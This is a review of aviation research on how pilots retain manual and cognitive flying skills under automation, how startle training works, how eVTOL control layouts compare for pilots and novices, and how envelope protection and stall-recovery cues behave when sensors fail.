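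Airline pilots train regularly, but automation takes away much of their everyday practice. Losing that practice could weaken their manual control of the aircraft, the mental skills of flying, or both. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested the two separately.

The 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in the study averaged 17,844 flight hours. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director all switched off. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers counted errors large enough to matter, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

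The pilots mostly flew well by hand. On an approach without a flight director, they met all 48 altitude assignments and 45 of 48 speed assignments. Two of the 16 pilots strayed from the descent path, but both noticed and broke off the approach. Speed control was weaker in the busy climb after an abandoned approach, where pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown versions.

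The pilots did much worse at the mental work. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it automatically, and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons. All but one could still tune a beacon. But seven of the 16 were off by at least 2 nautical miles in judging where to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot finished without an error. The pilots had remembered how to operate the equipment, but not to keep track of where they were and what came next.

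Casner and colleagues then secretly switched off the system that announces instrument failures and gave the pilots three of them:

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 came close to a stall |

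Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. The trouble came when they had to compare instruments, decide which to distrust and stop following the faulty one. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots triggered the stall warning four or more times, and one triggered it 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

Attention may help explain this. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who more often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who let their minds wander while the automation works gradually lose the habit of following the flight. The results are also consistent with some people simply being worse at both paying attention and flying.

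The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred a loss of skill partly from the pilots' own accounts of their thorough early training. The paper does describe an older experiment that measured change over time. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their scanning and control skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills declined significantly.

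The Flight Safety Foundation describes a less reassuring test of hand-flying, in which 30 pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automatic thrust, a flight director or a map display. About 75% said that they practised these skills often, yet their average grades were significantly below the FAA standard for airline pilots. These results may be compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because a pilot can be too rusty to meet a licensing standard without making errors as large as the ones they counted. The test also gives a reason not to rely on what pilots say about their own practice.

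*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) shows which cognitive skills fade when pilots stop flying altogether. The FAA-funded study compared 24 Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 pilots. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6–12 months earlier, and eight 12–24 months earlier.

Knowledge of how the flight management system, autopilot, automatic thrust and mode displays work together seemed to fade more than other kinds of knowledge. Pilots' ability to gather, combine and estimate information seemed to decline more than their ability to plan or communicate. A pilot returning from a long break may therefore sound well organised on the radio but be at greater risk of mode confusion. These findings are tentative because each group had only eight pilots. Lubold and colleagues also conclude that time away was not the only cause.

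The distinction affects how pilots should practise. When a pilot follows the flight director's bars by hand, the computer still determines where the aircraft should go. Casner and colleagues doubt that this maintains instrument scanning skills, and recommend some flying without the bars. They suggest inexpensive computer trainers might be enough for practising navigation and fault-finding.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that pilots fear showing up in the airline's flight-data monitoring if they fly less precisely than the autopilot. Many airlines discourage manual flying on passenger flights, and some ban it, which limits practice.

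### Training for the first half-minute

A short routine might help pilots just after something unexpected happens, if that is when they struggle most. *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016) tested such a routine on 40 airline crews, each with a captain and a first officer.

About half the crews had a briefing and then roughly an hour of simulator practice on events that would not appear in the test. The other crews had no startle training. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) lists the routine's steps: set the nose to the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, and only then analyse what is wrong.

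Each crew then flew one of two scenarios. In the high-altitude scenario, the aircraft briefly lost its air data and the autopilot disconnected, much as on Air France 447, and an engine fire warning followed. In the low-altitude scenario, a landing gear problem interrupted the approach when the crew had about 55 minutes of fuel left. Gillen scored the crews from 1 to 5, where 3 was the FAA standard for airline pilots.

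| Scenario | Trained crews | Untrained crews |
|---|---|---|
| High altitude | 3.73 (11 crews) | 2.67 (9 crews) |
| Low altitude | 3.70 (10 crews) | 2.60 (10 crews) |

Both differences were statistically significant, and all the crews eventually recovered. Every crew, including the untrained ones, had just completed its regular airline training. The untrained crews had met the FAA standard days or hours before, but on average they fell below it when they did not know what was coming.

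The size of the benefit is less certain. Gillen did all the scoring, and the trained crews were supposed to say the steps aloud during the test, so it would have been obvious who had been trained. The trained crews also had an extra hour in the simulator, and any relevant practice might have helped them. Nobody tested whether the benefit lasted, and Gillen lists this as a subject for further research. A stronger trial would give the untrained crews an hour of ordinary practice, use scorers who see only the flight data, and test everyone again six months later.

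In a later trial by Annemarie Landman and her colleagues, 20 airline pilots trained in an unfamiliar aircraft, one group with predictable practice and the other with less predictable practice (PsyPost, 2018). In a surprise test, the second group made better use of throttle and airspeed. The two groups were about equally surprised, so the less predictable training seems to have improved how pilots dealt with a surprise without making them less surprised.

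That benefit may not extend to every kind of surprise. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, from Delft University of Technology, notes that varied practice had helped with surprises related to the training, but that the best way to prepare for unrelated ones was still unknown. The Delft researchers therefore tested a general four-item checklist. EASA evaluated a similar idea with 40 KLM pilots, in a session short enough to fit into regular airline training.

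These general methods usually begin with a breathing technique and then help the pilot regain an understanding of the situation. Which step matters more depends on what impairs the pilot. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) now reports results from the 26-pilot experiment designed to separate startle from surprise.

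During each event, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Pilots who felt more startled responded more slowly, but there was no significant link between surprise and response speed.

This supports giving pilots something simple to do in the first moments after a fright. It is weaker evidence that surprise is harmless, because sorting odd numbers from even ones takes quick thinking but not the reasoning a pilot needs to work out why two instruments disagree. Several of the events, including a lightning strike and a false stall warning, also required no change in how the pilot was flying.

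Pilots also vary in how strongly they react to being startled. In *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*, about a third of the participants showed considerable mental impairment in a Boeing 737 simulator. An average improvement in a training trial could therefore come mostly from the pilots who react worst, whom airlines most need to reach.

### Which part of experience matters

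Experience can mean total hours, recent practice, time on a particular aircraft type or the content of a pilot's training. Total hours have the least support as an explanation of pilots' performance. They did not predict who would survive a runaway trim, and pilots averaging nearly 18,000 hours made basic navigation errors. Gillen also asked crews about military flying, aerobatic training and hand-flying habits, and none of the answers predicted their scores.

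The evidence for recent practice is better, but it comes from comparing existing groups of pilots. Beringer and Harris did not control which pilots had recently experienced an autopilot failure, and Lubold and colleagues did not control which pilots had stopped flying. Pilots who stay current may also differ from those who stop in health, motivation or the kind of work they do.

These studies provide little evidence about the effect of time on type. Zheng and colleagues tested only A320 captains and Casner's teams tested only 747 pilots, which removed differences between aircraft types but also made it impossible to measure their effect. Both groups in Landman's trial flew an unfamiliar aircraft, so the trial shows that the style of training can matter even without experience on the type.

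The causal evidence is strongest for the content of training, because researchers assigned the training in those trials. Casner, Geven and Williams help explain why content matters. They tested the same pilots in both conditions and changed only the form of the emergency, so differences in flight hours can't explain the result. The test pilots' 19-second advantage fits this explanation, since finding unannounced faults is part of their work, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of that practice from the effects of their extra hours and selection.

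## Simplified controls flown by pilots and by people who have never flown

Many eVTOL developers are trying to design automation, controls and displays so that pilots need less training and skill, an approach called simplified vehicle operations. If it works, a beginner should soon fly nearly as well as an instructor. Several teams have tested this in simulators, usually in good conditions and with every system working.

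### From stick to flight path

The eVTOL that Chakraborty and colleagues simulated at Auburn University weighs about 4,000 pounds and has eight propellers for lift and one at the back for thrust. Its flight computers set 29 quantities, including propeller speeds, blade angles and control surface positions. No pilot could manage them all by hand, so the control law works from four commands: how fast to climb, how hard to accelerate, how far to bank and how fast to turn the nose.

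In a hover, the vertical control commands a climb rate proportional to how far the pilot moves it, up to 1,500 feet per minute, so moving it a third of the way commands 500 feet per minute. The computers compare this with the measured climb rate and change the thrust of the lift propellers until the two match. When the pilot lets go, the commanded climb rate falls to zero and the computers hold the new height.

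To move forward from a hover, the aircraft lowers its nose so that part of the lift pulls it along. For small angles, the tilt in radians equals the commanded acceleration divided by g, so the maximum command of 0.2 g needs a tilt of about 11°. Above about 45 knots, the rear propeller provides the acceleration and the fuselage stays level. By 140 knots, the wing carries the weight and the lift propellers have stopped.

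The computers then work from an energy balance. If T is thrust, D is drag, W is weight, a is forward acceleration and γ is the angle of the flight path above the horizontal:

(T − D) / W = a/g + sin γ

Thrust in excess of drag can make the aircraft speed up, climb, or do both. A surplus equal to 10% of the aircraft's weight supports a steady climb of almost 6°, or a gain of about 2 knots every second in level flight. The computers use thrust to set the surplus and pitch to divide it between speed and climb, so the pilot can command speed and flight path separately.

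This stops working when the rear propeller is at full power or idling, and the computers then have to prioritize either speed or path. Two Auburn participants noticed the display switching back and forth between these priorities as they accelerated. One of them, a flight instructor, also reported that the nose dropped sharply when speed took priority.

The Auburn team connected the same control law to two sets of controls, one resembling an aeroplane's and the other a helicopter's:

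| Command | Aeroplane-style layout | Helicopter-style layout |
|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | Right stick, forward and back | Left lever, up and down |
| Move sideways or bank | Right stick, left and right | Right stick, left and right |
| Turn the nose in a hover | Twist the top of the right stick | Left lever, left and right |
| Speed up or slow down | Left stick, forward and back | Right stick, forward and back |

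In the aeroplane-style layout, some stick movements have different effects at different speeds. Suppose the pilot pulls the right stick back 30% of the way for one second and lets go. In a hover, the aircraft climbs at 450 feet per minute for that second, gains about 7 feet and stops. At 150 knots, the same pull sets how fast the flight-path angle changes. The maximum rate, in radians per second, is (g/V)(n − 1), where V is speed and n is the load factor limit of 3.8. That is about 20° per second at 150 knots, so the 30% pull steepens the path by 6°, and the aircraft keeps climbing at about 1,600 feet per minute until the pilot pushes forward.

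In the helicopter-style layout, the vertical lever commands vertical speed throughout the flight. Unified controls are meant to work consistently in hovering and forward flight. The Air Current reports that Joby adopted them for its eVTOL after studying lessons from a modified Harrier jump jet.

A stick can also command a position. Haworth, Feary and colleagues, in *Training the Powered-Lift Evaluation Pilot*, describe three levels of help that NASA built into a simulated eVTOL for slowing down and landing:

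| Level | How the aircraft slows down | What the right stick commands below 10 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot slows it by hand | Sideways speed over the ground |
| 1 | Automatically, by 2.5 knots per second | Direction of travel |
| 2 | Automatically, to a chosen hover point | The location of the hover point |

At level 1, an aircraft slowing from 60 knots takes 24 seconds and about 1,200 feet to stop, and a pilot who presses the button one second late will stop about 100 feet too far along. The display therefore shows the predicted stopping point, and the pilot presses the button when that point reaches the target. At level 2, the computers aim for the landing pad if the predicted point is close enough to it.

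### One aircraft, two layouts

Auburn's FAA-funded experiment compared five flight instructors, nine pilots or student pilots and seven people who had never flown. The instructors had 269 to 755 hours in command of an aircraft, and the pilots and student pilots had 3 to 1,209. Everyone flew both layouts, on different days, and about half started with each one. They watched a training video beforehand and had five minutes of free practice in hover and five in forward flight.

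The table gives average Cooper-Harper ratings, which the researchers derived from a questionnaire. Lower is better.

| Task | Layout | Instructors | Pilots and students | Non-pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb 25 feet and return | Aeroplane-style | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Climb 25 feet and return | Helicopter-style | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Move 400 feet sideways and stop | Aeroplane-style | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
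| Move 400 feet sideways and stop | Helicopter-style | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

In the sideways task, layout affected the ratings more than group did. All three groups rated the helicopter-style layout 1.0 to 2.8 points worse, while the group averages within that layout differed by only 0.6 points. The instructors' experience gave them no advantage there. In the vertical task, the groups differed about as much as the layouts did.

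The rating scale has uneven steps, so averages are only a rough guide and individual preferences are worth counting too. For the vertical task, 14 of the 21 participants rated the helicopter-style layout better and five preferred the aeroplane-style one. For the sideways task, 11 preferred the aeroplane-style layout, two preferred the helicopter-style one and eight rated them equally. A designer who tested only one of these tasks could easily have chosen the less preferred layout for the other.

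The sideways task was harder in the helicopter-style layout because the stick commanded a bank angle. A 15° bank accelerates a hovering aircraft sideways by about 5 knots every second. Levelling the aircraft stops the acceleration but not the drift, so the pilot has to bank the other way and level off again just as the drift ends. In the aeroplane-style layout, the stick commanded sideways speed, so the pilot could centre it and let the computers stop the aircraft.

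Six participants, including two instructors and three non-pilots, rated the helicopter-style layout 7 or worse in this task. Only one participant rated the aeroplane-style layout that badly. One instructor was also frustrated that the speed display was straight ahead when the task required looking 90° to the left.

#### Unintended inputs

Each layout also led people to move the aircraft in directions they did not intend. During the vertical task, nine participants reported accidental sideways inputs in the aeroplane-style layout, where the right hand controls both vertical and sideways movement. Nobody reported an accidental turn in the helicopter-style layout. When participants turned on the spot, eight accidentally climbed or descended in the helicopter-style layout, where the left hand controls both height and heading, but nobody reported such errors with the twisting stick.

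The simulator recordings support these reports. During the vertical task, ten participants drifted more than 3 feet to one side using the aeroplane-style layout, but only one did using the helicopter-style layout. Instructors also reported accidental inputs, but experience limited the effect. Every instructor stayed within 3 feet at least 98% of the time, while the least accurate non-pilot did so 68% of the time.

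In the sideways task, four people accidentally changed height in the aeroplane-style layout, and five drifted forwards or backwards in the helicopter-style one. A pilot with 1,209 hours pointed out that near the ground, an accidental change in height could fly the aircraft into the surface, while the other mistake would only move it forwards or backwards. The ratings do not reflect this difference in danger, because nobody crashed in the task.

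Chakraborty and colleagues did not pick a best option. They recommended studying whether better-shaped controls, more resistance or wider dead zones (the range of small movements that the computers ignore) would reduce the accidental inputs.

#### Overcorrection

Participants said the controls in both layouts were sensitive enough to make overcorrecting easy. Several also struggled to judge when to start slowing down, though they improved with practice.

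In some cases, the automation was correcting at the same time as the participant. When the sticks were centred and the aircraft was nearly still, the computers recorded its position and began returning it there. If the participant was still making small adjustments towards the target, the aircraft pulled away from the target. One non-pilot avoided this by constantly making small stick movements, which kept the position hold from engaging. The researchers traced the problem to the rules for engaging the hold, so more piloting skill would not have removed it.

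Several people noticed the start of a pilot-induced oscillation in roll as they slowed and descended to land. One instructor, flying the aeroplane-style layout, rocked from side to side and recovered by making smaller inputs. In that layout, the stick changes from commanding roll rate to commanding sideways speed as the aircraft slows from 50 to 40 knots. This change may have contributed, but the study did not test that.

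#### How far the results extend

The differences between individual non-pilots were often larger than the differences between groups. After landing with the helicopter-style layout, four of the seven non-pilots gave it the best rating, 1, and the other three gave it 9, 9 and 10. In the sideways task, one non-pilot stayed within 5 feet of the line the whole time with both layouts, while another did so 14% of the time with one layout and 12% with the other.

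All the non-pilots came from Auburn's aerospace engineering department, so they probably understood how aircraft move better than most people do. At least five participants, two of them non-pilots, said they had flown an earlier version of the helicopter-style simulator. None of the pilots had helicopter, airline or military experience.

The simulators did not move, and the researchers simulated no wind, turbulence, poor visibility or failures. The results show that some people without flying experience can complete short tasks in calm air with a working aircraft, but not that a typical member of the public could fly one safely.

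### Habits that no longer fit

Experienced pilots bring skill, but also habits that can cause errors with unfamiliar controls. Suppose an aeroplane pilot is flying an approach at 70 knots with Auburn's helicopter-style layout, holding the left lever down to descend at 700 feet per minute. The aircraft gets too low, so the pilot pulls back on the right stick, which would reduce the descent in an aeroplane but here reduces speed. Pulling halfway back for two seconds lowers the commanded speed by about 11 knots, and the aircraft keeps descending at 700 feet per minute.

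By the time the aircraft has slowed to 59 knots, its descent has steepened from 5.7° to 6.7°. The pilot sees it falling further below the intended path, which encourages them to repeat the mistake by pulling harder. This mistake is an example of negative transfer. The correct response is to ease the left lever up.

Several Auburn participants with aeroplane experience confused these controls. One instructor described a strong habit of pulling back on the right stick to climb, and a pilot noticed that they lost speed when trying to gain height.

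Habits can form quickly, even in people who have never flown. One non-pilot remembered that the earlier version of the helicopter-style simulator had stopped moving sideways when the stick returned to the centre. The new version kept drifting, so this participant had to brake hard and rated the sideways task an 8. An instructor also preferred the earlier behaviour. A software update that changes how the aircraft responds to the stick can therefore cause negative transfer even if the cockpit stays the same.

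Mai Ngam, Patel and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University studied what people expect before they touch any controls. They showed 18 videos of aircraft movements to 30 novices, ten flight simulator gamers, ten aeroplane pilots and ten helicopter pilots. Participants mimicked each movement with whatever gesture felt natural. The pilots and gamers made gestures that resembled the controls they already knew. The novices drew on driving and on flying they had seen in films and on television.

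No single layout is likely to feel natural to all these people. Even the novices, who had no flying habits to unlearn, had expectations. Participants gestured while watching a video, and no aircraft responded to them, so the study can't show whether people would fly better with the controls they imagined.

Other teams have compared actual controls. Another Embry-Riddle project, *A Comparative Study of eVTOL Inceptor Variations and Lessons Learned*, tested five variations with novices, aeroplane pilots and helicopter pilots. Feroskhan, Lu and colleagues (2025) recruited people ranging from F-16 and Apache pilots to drone pilots and complete beginners for *Comparing Different Pilot Control Schemes for eVTOL and Powered-Lift Aircraft*. They plan further tests of a "3+1" scheme, which usually means three axes on one stick and one on the other, as in Auburn's aeroplane-style layout.

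Manufacturers have not settled on a common control scheme. The Air Current's *Why eVTOL sims could be a bridge to the future* (2023) notes that Joby's aircraft does not fly like an aeroplane, a helicopter or the eVTOL from its competitor Beta. Experience on one eVTOL may therefore help little on another, and could cause new habit errors.

#### When the meaning changes during a flight

In a study for the US Air Force, *Automation and Augmentation on Human Performance in eVTOL Flight*, Emerson, Chaparro Osman and colleagues (2022) tested ten experienced aeroplane pilots in simulated eVTOLs. Five flew an aircraft with partly automated controls, and five flew a different, highly automated one. Each pilot flew the same route around Washington, D.C., four times, with less help from an instructor each time.

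The partly automated aircraft handled like an aeroplane in forward flight and like a helicopter in a hover. In forward flight, the pilot controlled speed mainly with power and height with pitch. In a hover, the pilot controlled speed by tilting the aircraft and height with a separate power control. Pilots often switched techniques too late and slowed down too much, sometimes stopping in mid-air short of the landing site.

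They had to speed up again on 11 of 15 approaches during the first flight and on 9 of 15 during the fourth. About two hours of practice barely reduced the problem, although the pilots' control of height improved considerably. The highly automated group also often added speed, on 7 and then 8 of 15 approaches, in their case because their instructors had told them to start slowing down early to avoid arriving too fast.

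Highly automated controls can be difficult for experts too. AVweb's *Air Force Studies eVTOL Pilot Training* reports that experienced pilots may need to "unlearn" some manual skills to avoid working against the automation. *Piloted Simulation Assessment of Minimum-Energy Transition Control Strategies*, by Kang, Lu and colleagues, describes earlier research on a control that commands acceleration and then holds speed. It suited people who had never flown, but test pilots found it less intuitive than conventional controls and needed more practice to become proficient with it.

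### What two hours of practice can do

In the 2022 Air Force study, all five pilots of the highly automated aircraft came within 1 knot of the target speed on every take-off, including their first. In the partly automated aircraft, one pilot overshot by 24 knots on an early take-off. By the fourth flight, most pilots in both groups stayed within 5 knots and 100 feet of their targets during most manoeuvres.

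These figures measure the pilot and the automation together. In the highly automated aircraft, the pilot selected a speed and the computers adjusted the power to hold it, so a steady 100 knots is weak evidence of the pilot's skill. The two prototypes also came from different companies and differed in their displays as well as their automation. The partly automated simulator gave the pilot no peripheral view below the torso, which made it harder to notice the aircraft sinking.

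*eVTOL Flight* (Emerson, Rizzardo and colleagues, 2023) compared pilots who had more than 300 flight hours with people who had none. Participants made four flights, the last without guidance, and instructors rated their hovering, take-offs, navigation and landings on a four-point scale. The experienced pilots did better overall, but both groups improved at a similar pace over about two hours. In some tasks, such as taking off in the highly automated aircraft, the beginners reached a level similar to that of the pilots.

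This is encouraging evidence that beginners can learn basic manoeuvres quickly. But beginners who improved at a similar rate did not necessarily catch up, and a four-point scale may hide differences between people who earn the top mark. According to HAI, a helicopter industry association, software tracked speed and height so that the instructors could focus on subtler aspects of performance. The instructors also guided the participants through the flights, so they could probably tell who was a beginner, which may have influenced their ratings.

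The type of experience also mattered. *Rotary-wing vs. Fixed-wing* (Chaparro Osman, Halverson and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 helicopter pilots with 28 aeroplane pilots after about two hours of training. The helicopter pilots' background helped them hover and take off, but more automation still improved their performance at both. The aeroplane pilots benefited from more automation when hovering, landing and navigating. Since navigating is the part of the flight most like flying an aeroplane, automation seems to do more than make up for missing experience.

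Experience may matter least when designers reduce the task to a single control. Kang and colleagues tested five people with no simulator experience, five with an average of 2,770 simulator hours and two certified pilots. Participants accelerated from a hover to 105 knots and slowed down again by following a moving target on a display. With this guidance, participants across the groups met the desired standard 92% of the time. However, an autopilot held the aircraft's height and participants did not have to steer, so the test left out most of what made Auburn's tasks difficult.

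Even qualified pilots may need a lot of instruction. For a NASA experiment, Haworth and colleagues trained aeroplane and helicopter pilots for a full day, adapting the lessons to each pilot's background. The lessons covered how the controls change with speed, how to rate the aircraft and how to use each level of landing assistance. The instructors limited practice in strong winds so that the pilots would not be fully used to these conditions before the experiment.

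The pilots rated the training highly, and the researchers judged them proficient by the end. But the pilots still found it hard to land accurately without automatic slowing. Many stayed in efficient forward flight for as long as possible to save battery power, then had to slow down sharply at the last moment.

Pilots practiced in a simulator where they turned the nose with pedals, but in the moving simulator used for the experiment they turned it by twisting the right stick. The instructors explained the difference beforehand, but anyone comparing pilots in such a study would need to check whether some adapted to the twisting stick faster than others.

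### When the assistance fails

A beginner who learns on simplified controls may never learn to fly without them. If a sensor or computer fails, the aircraft may revert to a more basic mode in which the same stick movement has a different effect. *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of Augmented Control Modes and Mode Reversions* examined such reversions in a simulated eVTOL. Normally, the stick commanded speed over the ground, and the aircraft held its position when the pilot let go of it. After certain faults, the stick commanded the aircraft's attitude instead.

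In a precision hover, handling fell from Level 1 to Level 2. That may be acceptable after a failure for pilots who know how to stop a drifting aircraft, but it does not show how a beginner would cope.

Auburn's sideways task gives some indication, because its two layouts differed in much the same way. One of the seven non-pilots gave a rating of 7 or worse with the aeroplane-style layout, which stopped the aircraft when the stick was centred, and three did with the helicopter-style layout, in which the aircraft kept drifting. Those three knew which layout they were flying and had practised with it. After a sudden failure, a beginner would also have to notice the change and work out what the stick now did.

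A direct test would train beginners only on the simplified controls, then switch them to the basic mode without warning while they were hovering near an obstacle. A second group would practise in the basic mode before facing the same switch. If only the second group kept control, training would have to include the basic mode, even if pilots seldom used it. Alternatively, designers could provide enough backup equipment to make the switch extremely unlikely, or have the aircraft land itself.

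### Who may fly simplified aircraft

Many eVTOLs have only one pilot station, so an instructor cannot take over from a second set of controls. According to The Air Current, Joby chose this arrangement for its weight-sensitive aircraft partly because F-35 pilots already train in simulators before flying alone. US rules traditionally required two sets of controls for flight instruction, but the FAA's powered-lift rule of October 2024 allows training with one.

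The rule also requires the pilot in command to hold a type rating for the powered-lift model being flown, which makes sense because controls vary so much between manufacturers. It offers alternative ways to gain the required experience, but only to people who already have a commercial pilot certificate and an instrument rating, so simplified controls alone do not let a beginner skip the usual path to carrying passengers for pay.

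The FAA's 2025 light-sport rule, known as MOSAIC, created a formal designation for simplified flight controls in small recreational aircraft. To qualify, an aircraft must let the pilot command its path without directly moving control surfaces or adjusting power, and its design must prevent loss of control whatever the pilot does. Sport pilots, who need less training than private pilots, may fly helicopters with this designation after training on the specific model.

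Under the FAA's ultralight rules, a person may fly a single-seat powered aircraft for recreation without a pilot certificate if it weighs less than 254 pounds empty, not counting floats and certain safety equipment. Some eVTOLs are designed to fit this category. A beginner can legally fly one alone without any training, including training for the loss of its automatic assistance.

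## Input limits, guidance cues and control shared with an adaptive autopilot

When someone flies without an instructor, only the aircraft can guard against a wrong stick movement. Designers have tried four kinds of help. Hard protection blocks the harmful part of a command, and soft protection makes the stick harder to move. Guidance shows the pilot the right input on a display. In shared control, the pilot and an autopilot divide the task. All four rely on measurements of what the aircraft is doing, so a faulty sensor can make any of them work against the pilot.

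### Blocking a command or resisting it

Suppose an airliner stalls when the wing meets the air at 16°, and its stall protection starts at 14°. The pilot pulls back far enough to reach 17°. With hard protection, the computers command the smaller of two angles:

commanded angle = min(angle the pilot asks for, 14°)

Hard protection holds the wing's angle of attack at 14° however far the pilot pulls. This helps most when a frightened pilot, experienced or not, pulls by reflex. With soft protection, as on the Boeing 777, a pilot who keeps pulling can still reach 17° and stall. The advantage of soft protection is that a pilot can exceed a limit for good reason, such as passing the normal load limit to avoid a collision.

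The table shows how three of the four kinds of help respond to the same pull when the angle sensor is wrong:

| Type of help | Sensor correct | Sensor reads 5° too high | Sensor reads 5° too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard protection | Holds the wing at 14° | Holds it at 9°, whatever the pilot does | Allows 17°, and the aircraft stalls |
| Soft protection | Stick gets heavier from 14° | Stick gets heavier from 9°, but the pilot can pull through | Stick stays light until after the stall |
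| Guidance | Cue calls for a lower nose at 14° | Cue calls for a lower nose at 9°, and the pilot can ignore it | No cue before the stall |

Stopping at an angle of attack of 9° can be dangerous. In the airliner model used in *Vertical Motion Simulator Experiment on Stall Recovery Guidance* (Schuet, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2017), the wing produces about a third less lift at 9° than at 14°. At a speed where the aircraft should be able to pull 1.5 g, a pilot held to 9° could barely maintain level flight. An automatic function that acts on a false reading can also push the nose down even when the pilot isn't pulling back, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

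Designers can fit several sensors and have the computers reject one that disagrees with the others. If too many disagree, the pilot may lose the protection, as happened on Air France 447.

Even with perfect sensors, the limit may be wrong. Schuet and colleagues describe a de Havilland Dash 8 that picked up ice while climbing out of St John's, Newfoundland, in 2005. At its weight it should have stalled at 94.5 knots. The stick shaker operated at 104 knots, normally a margin of nearly 10 knots, but the aircraft stalled at 103. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the higher stall speed means the wing had lost about 16% of its maximum lift. Researchers have proposed recalculating the limits in flight as an aircraft's condition changes, and conveying them to the pilot through forces on the stick.

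### Test pilots at a hard limit

The FAA funded Calspan, a flight research company, to study how pilots respond to hard limits. *FAA Fly-By-Wire Research Program* (Lotterio, McMahon and colleagues, 2016) reports on five test pilots who flew a twin-aisle airliner in a simulator that did not move. Four tried the protection against excessive wing angle during the landing approach, and three tried the protection against flying too slowly or too fast, at 38,000 feet.

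The pilots approached each limit in steps. They captured a target pitch or flight-path angle, then another, usually 1° higher, until the protection stopped them from reaching the next one. They did the same downwards. Afterwards they graded the system from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well it worked and how predictable the aircraft was.

The protection reliably kept the aircraft within its limits, and the pilots mostly gave it good grades for effectiveness, but some found it unpredictable. One pilot gave the wing-angle protection the top grade for effectiveness and the bottom grade for predictability. Another found that it stopped the aircraft at 12° when 14° should have been available. This pilot asked, "What is it saving me from?" when it activated at 5° on a later run.

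Protection often engaged abruptly, and two pilots felt the nose kick when it did. One of them then tried to level off from the high-speed limit and got into an oscillation, with the automatic thrust going fully up and back. A system that prevents the worst result of overcorrection can therefore cause a new oscillation at the limit it enforces.

Steering technique mattered even away from the limits. The stick commanded how fast the flight path changed, and the aircraft's nose responded with a noticeable lag. Pilots who made one smooth input and waited had less trouble than those who kept correcting. They saw having to change their technique as a fault in the aircraft. A marker on the display showed the flight path they had commanded, so they did not have to judge it from the delayed response. When the researchers removed the marker, one pilot's Cooper-Harper rating worsened from 4 to 7.

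The pilots also wanted to know what the protection was doing. One warned that pilots who cannot tell what the automation will do next will not trust it, and that accidents could result when it behaves differently from what they expect. The display gave few signs that protection was active, and the thrust levers did not move when the automatic thrust changed the power. Lotterio and colleagues expect better displays to make such a system considerably more effective.

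In a separate part of the study, the pilots tried a stick shaker and preferred it to the hard limits, even though it let them exceed a limit by accident. However, the simulated aircraft with the shaker also had different control laws, so the preference may partly reflect how that aircraft handled.

These grades are better evidence of what annoys test pilots than of which protection is safer. Test pilots may value the freedom to pass a limit more than line pilots, who rarely approach one. The pilot who gave the most favourable grades regularly flew aircraft with hard protection, which suggests that familiarity helps, though this is only one pilot. A hard limit should be most useful when a pilot is surprised or frightened, and nobody in the study was.

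### When pilots pull against the warning

Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Dash 8 Q400, crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009 after its captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the control column. The crew had earlier set a switch that made the warning, a stick shaker, operate at a higher speed as a precaution against ice, but they chose a landing speed that did not account for the switch. When the stick shaker operated, the nose went up and the aircraft rolled 45° to the left. A stick pusher, which moves the control column forward to lower the nose, also operated, but the crew did not regain control.

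Training may have encouraged the pull. According to Schuet and colleagues, the airline told pilots to recover from an approaching stall without straying more than 100 feet from their altitude, and some examiners failed pilots who strayed further. A pilot who has learned to hold altitude has a reason to resist any device that lowers the nose, and a soft limit works only if the pilot accepts its purpose.

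Stick forces may be better suited to preventing oscillation because they can restore feedback that pilots lost with fly-by-wire controls. In an experimental system called Smart-Cue, the stick pushes back when a control surface is moving at its top speed. A companion function, Smart-Gain, reduces the command produced by each stick movement. In the earlier example of an elevator limited to 15° per second, halving a ±20° command would cut the lag from 67° to 38° without reducing how far the elevator moves.

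The system has to detect when the control surface lags behind the pilot's command. A faulty position sensor could stiffen the stick when there is no lag, or leave it light while lag builds up.

### A cue that leads out of a stall

A stick shaker alerts the pilot to a stall but does not show how far to lower the nose or how much thrust to add. Schuet and colleagues at NASA tried to supply this information with software that calculated a recovery from the aircraft's measured state and the physics of flight, then moved the ordinary flight director bars to show the pilot how to fly it. The software recalculated continuously, so a pilot who strayed from the path got a new one starting from wherever the aircraft was.

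A new cue also showed how much thrust to use. This matters in airliners with engines under the wings, where thrust pushes the nose up. In 2007, the crew of a Boeing 737-300 at Bournemouth, England, applied full thrust as the aircraft approached a stall. The nose rose to 44° although they held the control column fully forward. The cue was calculated from how much thrust the elevator could counteract at the current trim setting.

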